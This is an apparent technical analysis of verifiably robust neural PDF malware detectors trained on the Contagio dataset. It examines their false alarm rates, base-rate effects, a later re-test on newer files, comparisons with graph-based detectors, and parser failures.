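| Model | FPR | Benign files flagged | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 2 | 0.02–0.27% |
| Robust A | 0.33% | 9 | 0.18–0.63% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 15 | 0.34–0.92% |
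| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 48 | 1.34–2.35% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 51 | 1.44–2.48% |
| Robust D | 2.30% | 62 | 1.80–2.93% |

The intervals assume the test files are a random sample of benign PDFs like those in Contagio, so they don't apply to benign PDFs from elsewhere.

The increase for Robust A+B is real. The model flagged at least 13 files that the ordinary network cleared, and chance would produce such a lopsided difference at most about once in 400 comparisons. The evidence of an increase for Robust A is weaker, and the counts for the monotonic model and Robust A+B+E are too close to rank.

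Verifiably robust training adds errors almost entirely on benign files. The ordinary network missed one of the 3,448 malicious test files, and no verifiably trained network missed more than two.

The published rates all use the same threshold, a score of 0. Flagging only files that score above 1, for example, would probably prevent some false alarms. But a proof would then have to show that the score stays above 1 throughout the box, so VRA would fall. Chen and colleagues don't report this trade-off, and some of the difference between networks may come from the choice of threshold.

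### Why insertion and larger distances cost more

Robust A, trained on deletion in one subtree, flagged 9 benign files, and Robust B, trained on insertion in one subtree, flagged 16. Training on deletion in two subtrees (Robust C) raised the deletion count to 28, and training on insertion in 41 subtrees raised the insertion count to 62. Larger boxes hold more vectors that resemble benign files, but that doesn't explain why insertion caused more false alarms than deletion.

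A likely reason for the false alarms is that a network trained against insertion gives benign content little weight. Under property E, a benign form that runs a script when it opens is therefore hard to classify as benign, even if it has metadata, accessibility tags and a long list of page features. Property B restricts the network less, because benign evidence spread over several subtrees can still count toward a benign classification.

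Deletion properties make the network flag malicious files that have lost some of their content. The resulting vectors have few paths, unlike those of most benign documents, so the network falsely flags fewer benign documents.

The contents of the boxes seem to matter more than their number, since Robust E trained on the fewest boxes, 6,867, and still flagged 52 benign files. The number might also matter, because every box pushes the network towards a malicious verdict and Robust B trained on about nine times as many as Robust A. Box count may help explain why Robust D flagged slightly more files than Robust E despite its smaller boxes, although a difference of ten files could also be chance.

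Training a network to resist deletion as well as insertion did not measurably increase false alarms. Robust A+B flagged 15 files and Robust B flagged 16, while Robust A+B+E flagged 51 and Robust E flagged 52.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Suppose a mail provider scans a million PDFs, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. If d is the share of malware detected, m the share of files that are malicious and f the FPR, then

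share of alarms that are correct = dm / (dm + f(1 − m))

Given 1,000 malicious files and 999,000 benign ones, the ordinary network detects nearly all the malicious files and raises about 700 false alarms, so 59% of its alarms are correct. The table also gives the result when one file in 50 is malicious.

| Model | False alarms per million files, 1 in 1,000 malicious | Correct alarms, 1 in 1,000 malicious | Correct alarms, 1 in 50 malicious |
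| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 699 | 59% | 97% |
| Robust A | 3,297 | 23% | 86% |
| Robust A+B | 5,594 | 15% | 78% |
| Robust A+B+E | 18,881 | 5% | 52% |
| Robust D | 22,977 | 4% | 47% |

If one file in 1,000 is malicious, an FPR of 1.89% means that 19 alarms in 20 are wrong. People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

The true share of malicious PDFs varies with the setting, and *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware experiments, says a realistic ratio for PDFs is hard to define. In the 2012 Hidost data it re-analyses, 6.5% of the files were malicious. *RIT-PDFMal-2026* (Alani and Damiani, 2026) cites a study of about 2 million PDFs from a scientific search engine, in which about 2% were malicious or had malicious content.

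The small test set makes this estimate uncertain too. The ordinary network raised only two false alarms, so if one file in 1,000 is malicious, anywhere from 27% to 83% of its alarms could be correct.

Whether Robust A+B is worth its extra false alarms depends on how many attackers try to evade the detector. In the one-in-1,000 example, it produces about 4,900 more false alarms than the ordinary network. If all 1,000 malicious files had an inserted subtree that fooled the ordinary network, the provider would get about five extra false alarms for each additional attack caught. If only ten did, it would get about 490 for each.

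### The released model on newer files

In 2025, Liu and colleagues re-tested Robust A+B+E, which they chose as the most robust version, to compare it with their own detector. They ran the model file that Chen and colleagues had released, which avoids any differences due to retraining. Nobody appears to have tested Robust A+B, the network with the lower FPR, on newer files and published the results.

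On Contagio, the released network was 99.15% accurate, detected 99.97% of the malware and correctly classified 98.11% of the benign files. All three figures match those from 2020.

Liu and colleagues then assembled 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign PDFs. The benign files included bills, books, test files and interactive forms. The researchers used checksums to exclude exact copies of Contagio files, and timestamps to confirm that the new files were collected later.

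On this set, the network's FPR was 25.28%, up from 1.89%, which amounts to about 6,070 false alarms. It missed 2.96% of the malware, or about 620 files, up from 0.03%. At these rates, a mail provider with one malicious PDF in 1,000 would get about 252,500 false alarms per million files, and only one alarm in 260 would be correct.

Liu and colleagues misstate several figures from the 2020 paper:

- They write that robust training raised the FPR by 1.78%. It rose from 0.07% to 1.89%, and 1.78% is the FPR of three of the monotonic models.
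- They call 50.8% an "adversarial success rate", but it is the share of reverse-mimicry files that Robust A+B+E detected.
- They give 50 training epochs and batches of 64, instead of 20 epochs and batches of 50.
- They write that earlier classifiers of comparable robustness have an FPR 71 times theirs. This is right for one of the two they cite, but for Robust A+B+E the ratio is 27.

None of this affects the re-test, because they didn't retrain the network.

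### Two other detectors on the same files

The comparison included several versions of Liu and colleagues' own detector and the conserved-features classifier from *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features*, again in its released form.

Their detector rewrites each PDF object as a list of entries, each giving a key and the type of its value. A script under /OpenAction, for example, might appear as "/OpenAction/JS, reference". A language model turns each object's list into a vector, and a graph neural network combines the vectors along all the references between objects, whereas Hidost keeps only the shortest path to each object.

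All of these classifiers learned to tell malicious files from benign ones using only Contagio. The three versions of the graph detector use different language models. Two use BERT models that the researchers trained, one on Contagio's files and the other on Contagio plus the newer files. The third uses text-embedding-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Classifier | Malware detected, Contagio | FPR, Contagio | Malware detected, newer files | FPR, newer files |
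| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.97% | 1.89% | 97.04% | 25.28% |
| Conserved features | 99.75% | 4.96% | 97.31% | 12.59% |
| Graph, BERT (Contagio) | 99.97% | 0.11% | 97.82% | 8.60% |
| Graph, BERT (both sets) | 99.94% | 0.07% | 98.14% | 4.77% |
| Graph, text-embedding-3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 98.33% | 3.58% |

Liu and colleagues recommend the BERT version trained on both sets, but it has an unfair advantage because its language model had already learned from the newer files, though without their labels. The version trained only on Contagio is a better comparison. Its FPR on the newer files is 8.60%, compared with 4.77% for the recommended version.

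The conserved-features classifier raised more than twice as many false alarms as Robust A+B+E on Contagio but only half as many on the newer files. A low false positive rate (FPR) on Contagio is evidently a poor predictor of the FPR on other files. Every classifier did much worse on the newer files. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct even at an FPR of 3.58%.

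Liu and colleagues also attacked the classifiers. The table gives the resulting ERA.

| Classifier | Gradient attack | Genetic attack | Reverse mimicry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 81% | Over 50% |
| Conserved features | 94% | 71% | Over 50% |
| Graph, BERT (both sets) | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Graph, text-embedding-3 | 93% | 99% | 32% |

The gradient results for the two kinds of detector aren't directly comparable. The researchers set the same attack intensity for both, but the attack makes different kinds of edit. It can flip any feature used by the Hidost classifiers, including those that record the exploit. Against the graph detector, it only adds or removes references between objects, so the object containing the exploit doesn't change.

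Reverse mimicry is a fairer test because it produces actual files. The recommended version caught all of them. The version whose language model was trained only on Contagio caught 42%, fewer than Robust A+B+E. The four versions that used just the average of the object vectors, without the graph, caught none.

### Did robust training cause the 25%?

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the false alarms. One is that benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones, which leaves old classifiers out of date. The other is that robust training puts too much emphasis on disguised malware at the expense of ordinary documents. Their test can't distinguish between the two because it didn't include a network trained on Hidost features without robust training. If such a network also flagged 25% of the benign files, robust training would not be the cause.

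Their other experiments give some indirect evidence. As a check on their design, they fed the raw text of each object to a standard BERT model and trained the same graph network on the output, without robust training. This classifier's FPR rose from 2.26% on Contagio to 24.42% on the newer files, almost exactly as much as that of Robust A+B+E. The FPR of another version, without the graph, rose from 0.41% to 17.72%. So training on Contagio is enough to produce false alarms on this scale, at least with some features.

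The conserved-features classifier also uses structural paths and was also trained on Contagio, yet its FPR was only 12.59%, so those two factors alone don't produce an FPR of 25%. Its model type, list of paths and robust training were all different, and any of these could account for the gap.

Old data and robust training may also make each other worse, and Contagio's contents suggest how.

### What the network learned from Contagio

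Contagio (2013) released the collection in a post dated 24 March, so the training files were at least seven years old when the PDF paper appeared at a conference and at least twelve when Liu and colleagues re-tested the model.

Contagio is also unusually easy to classify. In *PDF Malware Detection based on Stacking Learning* (2022), Issakhani, Victor and colleagues extracted 28 features from each file, such as its size and the number of scripts, and found that 44% of the resulting records were duplicates. Removing these left 8,268 of about 9,000 benign files but only 3,223 of 11,173 malicious ones. The VRA figures therefore probably rest on far fewer than 3,416 distinct pieces of malware, although files with the same 28 values can still have different structural paths. Duplicates affect the false positive rates much less.

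Their more important finding is that more than 74% of the malicious files had both a JavaScript entry and an /OpenAction entry, compared with 0.07% of the benign files, or about six documents. A network trained on Contagio can therefore treat a script that runs on opening as nearly conclusive evidence of malware while raising almost no false alarms. Property E encourages this because it prevents benign content from outweighing the script.

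The newer benign files include interactive forms, which often use scripts. If those forms make up many of the 6,070 false alarms, the property and the data together cause the problem, and adding benign documents with scripts to the training set might fix much of it. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't report which files the network flagged, but anyone with the files could check it by counting scripts.

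The path list is another weakness because all 3,514 paths come from Contagio. A recent document with newer kinds of structure may therefore seem to have little content, and the network learned to treat sparse files with few signs of normal use as suspicious.

### The newer files are not a sample of ordinary mail

The newer malware comes from *CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022*, a Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity collection drawn from 11,173 Contagio files and 20,000 files from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus programs. Excluding exact copies of Contagio files should leave mostly the VirusTotal ones. These are newer than Contagio's, but the collection dates from 2022, so the re-test can't measure how the network handles malware from later years.

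The benign files are a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues name GitHub, a government collection and the PDF Association, an industry body, among their sources. The government collection has only 1,000 files, so most of the 24,000 benign files came from elsewhere. They cite the PDF Association's *Stressful PDF Corpus*, which has over 32,500 files that users attached to bug reports for PDF software. Many are there because they made some program fail. A classifier that looks for odd structure will probably flag more of them than it would bills or books.

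Some of these files may not be benign, since the download page for the PDF Association's *stressful corpus* carries a warning that the corpus may contain malicious files. But hidden malware is unlikely to explain much of the 25%, because the best graph detector caught 98% of known malware and flagged only 3.58% of the same benign set.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many files came from each source. The 25.28% rate has a sampling error of about half a percentage point for their mixture, but the rate on a company's incoming mail could be much lower.

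### Parser failures

Liu and colleagues ran seven parsers, including Poppler (the parser Hidost uses), on all of their roughly 65,000 old and new files and counted how often each parser stopped before finishing.

| Parser | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| borb | 5,971 |
| pdfrw | 4,640 |
| pdfminer | 937 |
| Poppler | 632 |
| QPDF | 592 |
| MuPDF | 238 |
| Poir (their own) | 0 |

Poppler failed on 632 files, about 1% of the total. Even if all of them were newer benign files and the network flagged every one, they would account for only 2.6 of the 25.3 percentage points, so these failures can't be the main cause. Poppler might also have missed objects in damaged files that it finished reading, and the 632 don't include those files.

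The failures of pdfrw matter more for the proofs, because Chen and colleagues used it to build their boxes. The standard version failed on 7% of the files. If 7% of malicious files had no boxes, a VRA of 99% on the rest would be about 92% over all malware. The version that Chen and colleagues modified failed on less than 1% of the malicious files in Contagio, but nobody has reported its failure rate on newer files.

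Poir avoids failures by scanning the whole file for objects instead of relying on the cross-reference table. It also closes unfinished strings and fills in missing values with null. Zero failures means it always produces some output, which may differ from how the victim's PDF reader interprets the same damaged file.

### Other tests on newer PDFs

There seems to be no other published test of a verifiably trained Hidost network on recent files, but several newer studies offer evidence on whether old data is the cause.

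*TESSERACT* tested Hidost features over time, using a random forest trained on four weeks of files from 2012. The model's performance stayed stable over the next ten weeks, with minor dips in weeks 3 and 5. Hidost features therefore don't go out of date within a few months, but the gap between Contagio and the newer files is much longer than ten weeks.

Alani and Damiani collected 11,102 malicious PDFs submitted by users to VirusTotal between 2017 and 2025, and 13,235 benign PDFs downloaded from websites by a crawler. Their best classifier, a set of boosted decision trees, had an FPR of 0.18% and missed 0.9% of the malware. A model trained on recent examples can thus still easily tell recent benign and malicious PDFs apart, which supports the view that Contagio's age is a large part of the problem. However, the training and test files came from the same random split, so the result has the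 same weakness as the old accuracy figures on Contagio.

The classifier's most important feature was the number of times "/JavaScript" occurs, followed by whether the file has any real text and the file's size. These signs of malware were already useful in 2013, which is consistent with Robust A+B+E still catching 97% of the newer malware while its false alarms rose sharply.

The dataset records 42 values per file, mostly keyword counts, which aren't enough to compute structural paths. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) applies a new classifier to the same values, so it doesn't test the robust networks either. *PDFInspect* (2026) uses a much larger collection of 128,876 malicious and 133,237 benign PDFs, but evaluates a different set of features.

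*EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark of several file types, includes a "challenge set" of hard-to-detect malware that had already got past other detectors. A model trained on the benchmark's PDFs scored a malicious PDF from this set above a benign one in only 91% of random pairs. Recent training data helps much less with these files than with typical malware.

A direct test of the causes would need four networks: an ordinary network and Robust A+B+E, each trained once on Contagio and once on recent PDFs with a new path list. If both Contagio networks flagged about a quarter of a recent benign test set and both new ones flagged very few files, the cause would be the data. If only the two robust networks flagged many, the cause would be the robust training. On the desktop computer from 2020, the ordinary network trained in under a minute and Robust A+B+E in 84 minutes, so most of the work would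 be collecting recent PDFs and labelling them correctly.
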